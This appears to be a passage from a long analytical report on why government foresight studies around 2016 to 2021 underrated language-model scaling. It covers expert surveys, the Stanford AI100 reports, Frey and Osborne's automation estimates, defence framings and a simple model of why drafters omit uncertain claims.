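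In the foreword, the National Intelligence Council said its conversations with outsiders had helped reveal its blind spots. It mentioned high school students in Washington, civil society organisations in Africa, business leaders in Asia and environmental groups in South America. These groups covered many places and occupations, but a blind spot about a technical field is hard to find without someone from that field, such as a researcher who knew about scaling laws.

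The council also exchanged ideas with foresight teams in Canada, Finland, Sweden, Singapore, the OECD, the EU institutions and the UK Ministry of Defence. If it drew on the EU and British teams for its view of AI, that view predated GPT-3, because their reports dated from 2019 and 2018. The teams also read *Global Trends*, so several governments could have reached the same view of AI by reading one another, and each might have taken the agreement as confirmation. There is no record of this happening with language models, and such exchanges can just as easily expose mistakes.

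*Global Trends 2040* is therefore a poor example of academic scepticism about AI influencing a government report, because so few AI academics took part. Scholars of international relations could have picked up the prevailing view from colleagues or the press, but that would be a different and much looser explanation. The report also leaves open whether a panel of AI researchers would have done better.

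### What machine learning researchers expected

Surveys give a fair idea of what such a panel would have said. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them, or 21%, replied, and 82% of those worked in academia. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, or by about 2061.

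The answer depended heavily on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which is logically much the same question, the 50% point was 122 years away instead of 45. Respondents also gave earlier dates when asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% than when asked for the chance in a given year. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, compared with 74 for those who had studied in North America.

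A foresight team could also have obtained quite different dates depending on which experts it asked and how it worded the question. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported on a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, whose median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was around 2040 to 2050. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) pointed out that only 29 of that survey's 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and suspected that researchers who did not specialise in AGI would be more cautious. According to Grace and colleagues, the median in Walsh's own survey was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists.

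The researchers of 2016 were optimistic about particular tasks, though. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 milestones, and respondents expected AI to reach 20 of them within ten years. They thought machines would translate about as well as a fluent amateur by 2024, write simple Python programs at about the same time, and write a high school history essay that earned a high grade by 2026. These dates fell well within the council's twenty-year horizon. A panel drawn from these researchers would probably have given the council a more concrete forecast of what machines would do with language than the one it published.

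Such a panel would probably have missed the connection between the tasks. The questionnaire listed essays, translation and programming as separate milestones, each with its own date. None of the 32 milestones described a single language system that could do several of these jobs and would do them better as it grew. An official reading the results would have seen a list of narrow tools arriving one after another.

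The researchers' long-range expectations also changed little as evidence for scaling accumulated. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a survey in late 2019, reported a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, although several nearer milestones had moved closer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that the corresponding date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The samples and definitions differ somewhat, so a difference of a few years between surveys means little. But the central estimate barely moved between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3 all appeared in that period. It then fell by thirteen years in the first survey after ChatGPT. As a group, these researchers seem to have responded more to ChatGPT than to the papers that preceded it, much as officials did.

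Respondents to such surveys have long given distant dates. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 1972 poll in which most people attending a London lecture series thought something like human-level intelligence was at least 50 years away, which meant 2022 at the earliest.

### What language specialists thought of scaling

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers directly what they thought of larger models, which surveys about dates show only indirectly. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT was released. Its results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Almost three quarters of the respondents were academics,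 and Americans were overrepresented.

One statement in the survey was that, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but on average they guessed that 47% of their colleagues would, the widest gap between expectation and result in the survey. About 72% thought the field focused too much on scale. Half thought that at least some important problems would require explicit representations of language structure based on linguistic theory, which large language models lack.

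The statement about scaling was strong, and a researcher could reject it while still expecting larger models to matter a great deal. In the same survey, 57% called recent large-scale work a significant step towards AGI, and 73% thought it plausible that automation by AI would change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution had. A panel of these respondents would probably have concluded that large models were important but overrated, and not sufficient by themselves. The American commission had reached a similar position in its January 2021 draft. Researchers in 2020 were presumably no more optimistic about scaling than they were in 2022, though no comparable survey exists to confirm this.

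The gap between 17% and 47% means that more careful consultation could have led to worse foresight. An official who only followed the public argument would have thought researchers were about evenly split, and might have presented the continued growth of language models as a serious, disputed possibility, which would have been good foresight. A more conscientious official who polled a representative sample would have found only a small minority in favour, and might have dropped the subject.

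Researchers' work differed from their stated opinions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of AI research up to 2021, concludes that the field had narrowed to a single approach, building ever-larger deep learning models. This is consistent with the survey, since people tend to complain of too much focus on scale when their colleagues are doing a lot of it. A foresight team that tracked model sizes and research budgets would have formed a different impression from one that asked researchers for their opinions.

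### The Stanford reports of 2016 and 2021

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. It is the clearest documented case of academic opinion reaching government. AI100's organisers wrote in the preface to *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) that the project's first report had influenced discussions on government advisory boards in several countries.

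That first report came out in September 2016, nine months before the transformer. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) considers life in a typical North American city up to 2030, and gives most prominence to self-driving cars, which the panel expected to be commonplace soon. The panel found no "general purpose" AI and wrote that each application needed "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". AI100's *AI Research Trends (Annotated)* treats language processing as a branch of machine perception, notes some interest in systems that can hold a conversation, and describes large-scale machine learning as adapting existing algorithms to very large sets of data. These views were reasonable in 2016, but a government adviser who learned about AI from the report would have come away thinking that every new ability requires its own engineering project, a belief that GPT-3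 later contradicted.

The 2021 panel did not have that excuse, because it began work in the autumn of 2020, a few months after GPT-3 was released. Of its 17 members, 13 came from universities or research institutes, three came from companies (Google, LinkedIn and Sony AI), and one listed no affiliation. In AI100's *Does it appear “building in how we think” works* (2021), the panel noted GPT-3's record size and cited OpenAI's estimate that the computation in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. It called growth at that pace "unsupportable". It also mentioned carbon emissions, the shortage of data in fields such as transplant surgery, and the ease with which small changes to an image could fool a vision system. It concluded from these problems that the dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end". It thought the greatest progress of the next decade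 might come from neurosymbolic AI, a hybrid approach that the American commission also had hopes for.

The panel was right that computation could not keep doubling every three and a half months for long, since that means growing about elevenfold a year. But growth can slow a great deal without stopping. If computation grew threefold a year instead, it would still increase by a factor of more than 200 in five years, and under the scaling laws the models would keep improving. The chapter's footnotes cite the estimate of how fast computation was growing but not the research on how much models improved with more of it.

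The same panel was more open to the idea in AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, which describes transformers trained on unlabelled text as "a promising tool for creating more general AI systems", able to take on difficult tasks immediately or after a little retraining. Such systems fall between narrow AI and AGI, a category missing from the council's chart. The panel still judged that AI was very far from human abilities in areas such as common sense, and might never reach them without a closer connection to the physical world.

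Academics also disagreed. Russ Altman, Erik Brynjolfsson and Percy Liang, who had co-written the Stanford-led report that called large models a paradigm shift one month earlier, sat on the committee that oversaw AI100. A government that looked to Stanford for guidance on the future of AI in the late summer of 2021 could have read that deep learning was taking over or that its dominance might be ending, depending on which report it chose.

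The experts had also learned from experience to be cautious. The self-driving cars predicted in the 2016 report did not arrive on time, and AI100's 2021 summary states that the predicted rapid progress "failed to materialize". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist on the 2016 panel, had published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and space travel in January 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) explained that he had made them because he saw "an immense amount of hype". Someone who has spent years correcting exaggerated claims about one kind of AI has good reason to distrust claims about the next, but that distrust will sometimes be mistaken.

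### How an average hides a minority

If the 17% in the language survey is roughly right, a panel of twenty such researchers would include three or four who thought scaling could solve nearly everything. Whether the panel's findings reflect their opinion depends on how the organisers combine the answers.

Suppose that three of the twenty panelists put the chance of some major advance through scaling at 60%, and the other seventeen put it at 5%. The median, the middle value when the answers are put in order, is 5%. This is the majority's answer, and it doesn't show that anyone disagreed. It would still be 5% if nine of the twenty held the minority view. The mean is (3 × 60 + 17 × 5) / 20, or about 13%. It reflects the three higher estimates, but nobody on the panel believes 13%, and in a government report it would probably appear as "unlikely".

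Averaging is a sensible way to forecast, and Grace and colleagues note that combined predictions are often much better than those of one person chosen at random. But for a foresight team, the most useful result of this panel is that three informed people are twelve times as confident as the rest. A team that noticed this could ask them what they had seen. A small panel might not include these three people. If 17% of a field holds a view, a random group of five will include nobody who holds it about 39% of the time, and a group of twelve about 11% of the time.

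Prose summaries of discussions played down dissent in a similar way. BigDATAwire (2021) reported general agreement in an expert discussion of GPT-3 that models trained on images and sound as well as text would become more common. It also quoted one participant who found GPT-3 "completely alien" and said it was the first system for which asking about AGI was "not a dumb thing". Because the article presented the agreement as a finding and the dissent as a colourful remark, an official condensing it into two lines would have kept only the agreement.

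In the 2016 survey, the average forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, but also a 10% chance within nine years, or by 2025. A report would normally include a scenario for a one-in-ten chance that machines would outdo people at every task within a decade. Anyone who quoted only the 50% date would have left that chance out.

### Researchers with something to sell

Many of the people most confident in scaling worked for a handful of companies, especially OpenAI, because only a few organisations could pay for the experiments. According to AI100, GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to build. Microsoft supplied the computing. Researchers who had watched the loss fall as predicted over several orders of magnitude of scale had better grounds for confidence than those who had only read about it.

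*Global Trends 2040* lists 112 names, none recognisable as a researcher from OpenAI or DeepMind, and the 2021 Stanford panel included no one from either company. No published rule excluded them, so the reasons for their absence are conjecture. Organisers tend to invite senior people with broad interests, and the scaling researchers were often young and specialised. A report on the whole world has room for only a few AI experts. Company employees may also be unable to discuss unpublished results, which a foresight team would most like to hear about.

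Adding people from industry might not have helped. In the language survey, respondents who worked in industry were less concerned about the influence of private firms, but the ten strongest demographic correlations that Michael and colleagues list include none between sector and opinions about scale. The American commission is stronger evidence. Its fifteen members included Matheny and executives from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, yet it left larger models off its list of research frontiers. It would have needed the people who ran the experiments, or someone prepared to argue their case.

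Governments had good reasons to keep researchers at companies such as OpenAI at some distance from the drafting. By the middle of 2020, OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, and a government report describing larger models as the future of AI would have helped it raise money, recruit staff and argue for public spending on computing. The main evidence for scaling also came from OpenAI, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the largest training runs. Governments had recently heard confident forecasts about self-driving cars from the firms building them. An official who gave OpenAI's researchers a large role in a 2020 report would have struggled to explain the choice if progress had then stalled.

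Academics also have interests. A university group that cannot afford to train large models has reason to hope that other methods will prevail. In the same survey, 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry, and people who held that view were more likely to think the field focused too much on scale. The academics' concern may be entirely justified, but they are not neutral, so a panel that excludes companies still has a stake in the answer, though a less visible one.

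A foresight team can question interested parties without letting them write the conclusions, as legislative committees do with witnesses. It could have asked OpenAI for its measurements, published them alongside a statement of the company's interest, and invited a sceptic to reply. A government could also have commissioned an inexpensive test of part of the claim, without relying on anyone's opinion about where scaling would lead. The scaling-law study had included very small models, so a university group with modest equipment could have trained a range of small models to see whether the loss fell along the published curve. This test could not have confirmed that the curve continued up to the size of GPT-3.

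## AI seen as job automation and autonomous weapons

An official who read the GPT-3 paper in 2020 still had to decide what it was relevant to. Many of those who wrote about AI for governments had come to the subject asking either how many jobs machines would take over or what would happen when machines fought wars. Such a question acts as a frame, a settled idea of what a subject is about that people use to decide which evidence matters, and is one form of Ansoff's mentality filter. Somebody counting threatened jobs looks for occupations that a machine could perform from start to finish, and somebody planning a future army looks for machines that sense, move and shoot, so both see a program that continues a piece of text as a side issue.

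### How 47% of American jobs came to be at risk

Much of the debate about jobs goes back to *The Future of Employment*, by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013), which estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. Economists had mostly assumed that computers could take over only routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. Frey and Osborne argued that machine learning had removed this limit, because a program given enough examples could learn a task whose rules nobody could write down. Their favourite example was driving. In 2004 two economists had doubted that anyone could find the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic, and six years later Google announced that it had self-driving cars.

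Frey and Osborne began with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and abilities involved in each occupation. After matching it to employment statistics, they had 702 occupations, covering about 138 million jobs. They and a group of machine learning researchers then labelled 70 of these by hand, choosing only the occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1, meaning automatable, if the group thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given plenty of data. Otherwise it got a 0.

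To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, the researchers assumed that three bottlenecks would hold automation back. They represented these with nine O*NET ratings:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces
- creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

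A classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, then worked out how the nine ratings related to the labels. It turned each occupation's ratings into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

Here x is the list of nine ratings and f is a function learned from the labelled occupations. The probability is 0.5 when f is zero and approaches 1 as f grows. Frey and Osborne chose a Gaussian process, which lets f take many shapes while giving similar values to occupations with similar ratings. They trained it on half of the labelled occupations, tested it on the other half, and repeated this a hundred times with different halves. On average it scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 counted as high risk and employed 47% of workers. Another 19% worked in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% in occupations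 below 0.3.

The good test score shows only that the experts' labels were consistent with the nine ratings; the experts could still have been wrong about what machines would be able to do. All nine ratings describe the job, so the state of technology entered the calculation only through the 70 labels and the choice of bottlenecks. Both dated from 2013, and no later advance in AI could change any score unless somebody redid the labelling, yet governments were still quoting the results years later.

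The program's estimates could also override the experts' labels. The experts had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the program gave waiters a 0.94 probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne treated their own labels as noisy and regarded such changes as likely corrections.

### What the bottlenecks implied about writing

Frey and Osborne thought creative work such as poems, jokes and scientific theories was hard to automate because it is difficult to state what people value in it clearly enough to put into a program. They did not think novelty itself was hard for a computer, since programs could already draw and compose music. But to make a subtle joke, they thought, a computer would need knowledge as rich as a person's. They also thought chat programs kept failing to convince the judges of an annual contest that they were human largely because someone would have to supply the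 programs with common sense, much of which is hard to articulate. They therefore thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades, or socially demanding ones in the next decade or two.

Both judgements rest on the idea that somebody has to spell out taste and common sense for the machine. Language models instead learned whatever taste and common sense they have from large amounts of text. Frey and Osborne came close to recognising this possibility. Their main argument was that data could replace rules, and they applied it to translation, where programs learned from United Nations documents in six languages. They did not extend it to writing in general, which was reasonable in 2013, four years before the transformer.

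The scores for some occupations that involve language, with truck driving for comparison, show the result.

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation | Label given by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | None |
| Software developers (applications) | 0.042 | None |
| Editors | 0.055 | None |
| Reporters and correspondents | 0.11 | None |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | None |
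| Computer programmers | 0.48 | None |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | None |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | Automatable |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 0.94 | Automatable |
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | None |

The experts labelled technical writers and paralegals as automatable, so they did not think all writing was safe. They gave no label to authors, editors or reporters, whose low probabilities came from the classifier. The paper's text is a better guide to the automation of software work than its scores. Frey and Osborne wrote that much of software engineers' work might soon be automatable, and that large databases of code could eventually lead to "algorithms that learn how to write programs" from a person's specification. This is a fair description of Codex, which appeared eight years later. Readers who used only the table of scores missed this forecast, since application developers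 received one of the lowest scores, presumably because O*NET rates their work as highly original.

The paper also implied that machines would first replace most workers in transport, logistics, office support and production. Progress would then slow until engineers overcame the remaining bottlenecks, and creative and social work would be automated last. A labour ministry that accepted this sequence would have watched lorries and warehouses for the first signs of automation and had no reason to look for early progress in writing.

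### From 47% to 9%

The best-known criticism was *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016), which the OECD commissioned from three German economists. It argued that machines take over tasks, not whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. The Oxford study gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of them could do their work without group work or face-to-face contact. For shop assistants, the figures were 92% and 4%.

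Arntz and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the Oxford scores from the tasks individual workers reported in a survey and from characteristics such as education and income. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each American worker matched several scores, and the model repeatedly gave more weight to those that best fit the worker's answers. They then applied the model to 21 countries. On average, 9% of jobs had a predicted risk of at least 70%, with national figures ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria. The American figure was also 9%.

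The new model was fitted to the Oxford scores and so inherited their assumptions about which tasks are hard to automate, which weakens it as a refutation of the Oxford study. Part of the fall from 47% to 9% may also come from the 70% cut-off. Predictions of this kind tend to lie closer to the middle than the numbers they are fitted to, so many jobs that had been just above 70% would drop below it. The two papers disagreed about how many workers were at risk, but Arntz and colleagues agreed with the Oxford study that less qualified workers would bear most of the cost.

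Later studies reached broadly similar conclusions. The Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018) summarised a second OECD paper, which built on the Oxford work and classified 14% of jobs in 32 countries as highly vulnerable to automation and another 32% as somewhat less vulnerable. For the Brookings Institution, Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019) estimated an average automation potential of 24% for occupations that require a bachelor's degree and 55% for those that do not. They correctly warned that this could change as AI began to affect better-paid, non-routine work, but they based their estimates on the tasks machines could already do.

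### The White House report of December 2016

The American government took up these estimates quickly. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which followed a broader White House report on AI published that October, put researchers' estimates of the share of jobs threatened over the next decade or two at "from 9 to 47 percent". Two days after the economic report came out, the Oxford Martin School (2016), where both researchers behind the higher estimate directed a research programme, announced that the White House had cited their work.

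Presidential staff concluded that automation mainly threatened the jobs of lower-paid and less educated workers. According to the technology site IoT For All, the staff used the Oxford scores to estimate that automation endangered 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour, 31% of those paying $20 to $40, and 4% of those paying more. Their near-term examples were driving and housecleaning. Most of their proposals followed from this conclusion, including better schooling, retraining and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs.

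Staff at the Executive Office of the President reported that the best system's error rate on a well-known image recognition test had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. They inferred that machines might soon take over workplace tasks that require understanding images. They also named more powerful computers as one of three causes of recent progress. Steady improvement on a research benchmark could therefore count as evidence when it was relevant to recognisable jobs such as driving. The falling loss of language models was a similar trend, but before 2020 it would have been hard to say which jobs it would affect.

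Slow progress on robots then made people more sceptical of automation in general. MIT's *2020 Final Report* (2020), from the university's study of the future of work, found that automation had not transformed the labour market and that developers had pushed back their deadlines. This was accurate for factories and vehicles, and a useful correction. But the report appeared in the year GPT-3 was released, and a reader could easily have assumed that AI as a whole was progressing as slowly as robots.

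### Who turned out to be exposed

*GPTs are GPTs*, published in 2023 by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, examined a similar question for language models. It also used O*NET, and rated each task by whether a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without loss of quality. About 80% of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks met this test, and about 19% had jobs in which at least half did. Higher-paid occupations were generally more exposed, the reverse of the earlier finding, and jobs that relied on writing and programming were particularly exposed.

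Halving the time a task takes is much easier than replacing a worker, so one set of figures cannot be subtracted from the other. OpenAI also had an interest in showing that its products were capable. But the difference in what was measured does not easily explain the change in direction by itself, and data on actual use also support the change. In early 2025, Kunal Handa and colleagues at Anthropic matched millions of conversations with the company's Claude models to O*NET tasks. Computing and mathematical work accounted for about 37% of the conversations. Use was highest in occupations with middling to high pay and low in the lowest- and highest-paid occupations.

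Later that year Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft analysed 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant and ranked occupations by how well AI applied to their work. Translators, historians, and writers and authors were near the top, while dredge operators and bridge tenders were near the bottom. The Oxford study had given writers a 0.038 probability of automation and bridge tenders 0.97. The reversal was only partial, because telephone operators and customer service staff, which Frey and Osborne had put at 0.97 and 0.55, were also near the top of Microsoft's list. Chatbot conversations don't show whether anyone has lost a job, but they do show where language models were useful, and a government in 2016 would have expected AI to affect other occupations.

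### Sensors, vehicles and decision speed

Defence ministries first approached AI through autonomous weapons. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and it excludes systems for cyberspace operations. Officials applying it had to think about sensors, target recognition and how vehicles behave under attack. By 2018 governments were also discussing a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations. These serious questions took up much of the available attention, and most of them had nothing to do with text generators.

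Human-machine teaming was the more constructive half of the same discussion, and the American AI commission later put it at the forefront of research. *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a UK Ministry of Defence concept note meant to guide planning to 2035, covered only "the era of narrow AI". It put artificial general intelligence beyond its scope and warned that its assumptions would no longer hold if such AI approached. It did not discuss what might come between narrow and general AI, although a footnote said that narrow tools can, with modification, serve a variety of tasks.

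In much of its reasoning, the UK Ministry of Defence valued onboard intelligence chiefly because it reduced the need for communication. A remotely operated drone depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. The more the drone can decide for itself, the less it needs the link and the harder it is to stop. The ministry's other recurring concern was speed. Military planners describe a decision as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and whoever completes the loop faster has the advantage. A single sortie by a Reaper drone already produced as much data as 20 to 40 laptops hold, and officials wanted software to filter it before it overwhelmed commanders.

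Two years before the scaling laws were published, the ministry had a very good list of things to watch in AI. Its officials named computing capability, algorithms and data as the three pivotal elements, supported by skilled people and investment. They noted that companies were outspending governments and would keep the best systems, and that whoever acquired the best AI might gain a permanent advantage.

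The UK Ministry of Defence mostly wanted computing that would fit inside a vehicle. It listed size, weight, power and cost among the main constraints, and compared low-power AI chips to high-grade steel in the Victorian age. It recommended research into energy-efficient AI and alternatives to deep learning. One example was a program that beat American fighter pilots in simulated combat with no more processing power than a $35 computer. An official thinking of this example would have expected military AI to become smaller and cheaper, and might not have asked what the largest machines could do.

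A Dutch think tank had already noticed this narrow focus. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, written with financial support from the Dutch defence ministry, De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs (2017) drew a grid with three levels of AI (narrow, general and superintelligent) and four layers of defence, widening from the armed forces to the ministry, the rest of government and society. They found that most writing on the subject covered only one corner of the grid, the use of narrow AI to help soldiers with their current tasks. They advised smaller countries to focus on other parts of the grid, because the great powers would outspend them in that corner.

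De Spiegeleire and colleagues asked about the work that defence ministries do instead of the weapons they buy, which led them to office work. They expected learning programs to take over many functions of the ministries' civil servants, including policy analysis, and foresaw an enormous market for software to manage government paperwork. This was closer to how people later used language models than anything in the British note's chapters on drones and headquarters. However, they did not predict the technology itself, which hardly existed in 2017, and their grid, like the chart in *Global Trends 2040*, had no column between narrow and general AI.

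### GPT-3 as each analyst would have seen it

Two hypothetical but competent analysts, one in a labour ministry and one in a defence ministry, each receive the GPT-3 paper in the summer of 2020 and have a day to write a note on it. They judge it by criteria taken from the documents above.

| Finding about GPT-3 | Labour analyst | Defence analyst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readers could hardly tell its short news articles from real ones | Covers part of a reporter's job | Sends it to colleagues who work on propaganda |
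| It did many tasks from a few typed examples | Finds no occupation it could fully replace | Sees a possible use in headquarters |
| It had 175 billion parameters | Leaves this out | Notes that it will not fit in a vehicle |
| Its longer passages contained contradictions | Concludes that a person must check the work | Doubts that anyone could certify it |
| Loss kept falling predictably with more compute | Leaves this out | Leaves this out |

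The labour analyst asks the Oxford question, whether a machine could now do all of a writer's tasks. The answer is no, because writers also interview people, check facts and sustain an argument over hundreds of pages, so the score stays at 0.038. Technical writers already have a label of 1, so that doesn't change either. In the note, the analyst might write that text generation has improved and could assist some office workers.

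The method does not account for partial automation across many occupations. A system that does a tenth of the work in two hundred occupations scores zero in all of them, though it may matter more than one that replaces a single occupation entirely. The task-based approach of Arntz and colleagues would in principle have been more sensitive to partial automation, but its scores came from the same labels. The original method could have reflected GPT-3 only if someone had already judged the model important. If someone had repeated the labelling in 2020 and given writers a 1, the classifier would probably also have raised the scores of editors, reporters and other occupations with similar ratings.

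A defence analyst would have found GPT-3 poorly suited to autonomous weapons. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 350 gigabytes, so a drone could use it only over the radio link that autonomy is supposed to make unnecessary. The UK Ministry of Defence had also warned that industry would struggle to certify systems whose behaviour is unpredictable and hard to explain, as GPT-3's was. The model would have been most useful at headquarters, where officials hoped for an "intelligent assistant service" to handle commanders' requests for information. An imaginative analyst would have given that use a paragraph and spent the rest of the note explaining why the model was unsuitable for the field.

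Neither analyst would have made a mistake by the standards of the job. The last row of the table lists no consequences because each analyst wants to know what the system can do now for a given purpose. Readers take an interest in the rate of improvement only once they believe that the thing improving matters, as White House staff believed about image recognition.

### Disinformation, where text generators did count

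A third frame treated AI as a means of spreading disinformation, and here analysts easily saw why a text generator mattered. In 2017 De Spiegeleire and colleagues mentioned the effects of "computational propaganda" on democratic processes in 2016. OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 in 2019 encouraged this view. By early 2021 both *Global Trends 2040* and the American commission were warning about synthetic media, and researchers at Georgetown University were testing GPT-3's ability to write propaganda.

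Many officials did notice language models and treated them as a disinformation problem. This counts against a simple version of the framing explanation, in which officials missed the models because they had no category for them. But an analyst of disinformation wants to know whether a machine can deceive readers, at what cost, and how anyone would detect it. The first question can be answered almost completely from GPT-3's news articles, without considering its arithmetic, translation or early attempts at code. Scale matters to such an analyst mainly because larger models write more convincing fakes, and once the fakes are convincing, further growth adds little.

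Foresight teams using this frame therefore included the evidence on language models but confined it to one topic. This may even have made the evidence easier to underweight, since a team that had a paragraph on deepfakes and false news could reasonably feel it had covered machine-written text.

### Cause or reflection

It was reasonable for governments to focus on job automation and autonomous weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence expected cheap drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, to turn some expensive weapons into liabilities, and this has largely happened in the war in Ukraine. The warnings about clerical and telephone jobs have also held up reasonably well. In 2018, ministries would have served the public badly if they had ignored both subjects to study language models.

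Nearly all the documents discussed here appeared before GPT-2, so framing AI as a matter of jobs and weapons can help explain the neglect of scaling only to the extent that people still framed it that way in 2020 and 2021. That is plausible, since official reports stay in use for years and later authors borrow their categories, but no document records a foresight team setting GPT-3 aside because it concerned neither jobs nor weapons.

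These two views of AI may also have followed the division of work in government. Five offices produced the White House report on automation, and four of them dealt with economic, domestic or budget policy, which helps explain why they wrote about employment. British defence officials wrote their note to support an existing plan for future forces. A labour ministry that devoted a chapter to computing clusters would have had to explain why the subject was its responsibility. If this division of work was the cause, changing how officials thought about AI would have achieved little unless governments also assigned someone to follow general-purpose systems.

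Departmental responsibilities do not fully explain this focus, however. Frey and Osborne were academics outside government, and they also assumed that creative work would be hard to automate, as governments later did. Departmental boundaries also do not explain why the National Intelligence Council and the American commission did not give language models more weight.

The study by Eloundou and colleagues is a better test. It kept the focus on jobs, the occupational database and even the practice of having people rate what machines can do, yet it reached nearly the opposite conclusion about who was exposed. The main change was the machine the raters had in mind. Thinking about AI in terms of jobs therefore did not by itself prevent anyone from seeing the importance of language models. The assumption that AI advances one task at a time, with separate engineering for each, did more damage. White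 House staff described AI as a collection of technologies applied to specific tasks, and the British note and the reports with no particular interest in jobs or weapons relied on the same idea.

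## Official caution about speculative claims

An official who no longer held that assumption by 2020, and who privately expected larger language models to change a great deal, could still have left them out of a report. Foresight teams write for ministers and the public, and a prediction that later looks foolish can hurt a team more than one it never made. The explanation that officials understood the information but left it out is hard to test, because readers cannot see what officials decided not to write.

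### When it pays to leave a claim out

A simple model shows how a reasonable person could omit a credible claim. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, in the drafter's own opinion. Including a claim that proves false costs the drafter F, and omitting one that proves true costs M. The expected cost of including it is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of omitting it is p × M. Including it is cheaper when

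p > F / (F + M)

If including a false claim does nine times as much harm as leaving out a true one, the drafter should include only claims that are more than 90% likely to be true. If leaving out a true claim does nine times as much harm as including a false one, the threshold is 10%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either harm for a foresight team.

False alarms and omissions affect the drafter and the public differently. A false alarm can be traced to its drafter, and journalists can quote it the same week. The harm from an omission may take years to appear, when the drafter has probably moved to another post. The drafter also attracts little blame if every other government's report left out the same thing. For the public, a false alarm mostly wastes some officials' time and perhaps some research money, while an omission can leave schools, courts and armed forces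 unprepared. With the numbers above, a claim that is 60% likely falls well below the drafter's threshold and far above the public's, even if both agree on the evidence.

Lars Brozus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, writes in *The Difficulty of Anticipating Global Challenges* that the policymakers who read such reports fear having to act quickly without knowing what their decisions will do, because they know they will take the blame. They also remember failed forecasts, such as the predictions of the 1960s and 1970s that overpopulation would soon exhaust the world's resources. Each false alarm makes it harder to persuade them of the next warning, which raises F. But governments that have paid for early warning are also disappointed when no warning comes, so M is not zero.

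The model treats inclusion as all or nothing, but a drafter can also hedge a claim, attribute it to experts or put it in a scenario. Each of these should lower F. If F falls from 9 to 1 while M stays at 1, the threshold drops from 90% to 50%. The threshold should fall further in a set of scenarios, because nobody expects them all to come true. The model therefore explains omissions from forecasts better than omissions from foresight reports. It can also explain any omission after the fact if F is assumed to be large enough, so it needs independent evidence of how damaging false alarms were.

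### Robots with the vote

In December 2006 the British government's Horizon Scanning Centre, part of a forerunner of today's Government Office for Science, published a large set of short scans. One of them, a little over 700 words long, was by the consultancy Outsights and the pollster Ipsos MORI and considered whether robots might one day receive legal rights. The two firms rated the idea as unlikely (one star out of three) and distant (21 to 50 years or more), which is how horizon scanners are supposed to label such ideas.

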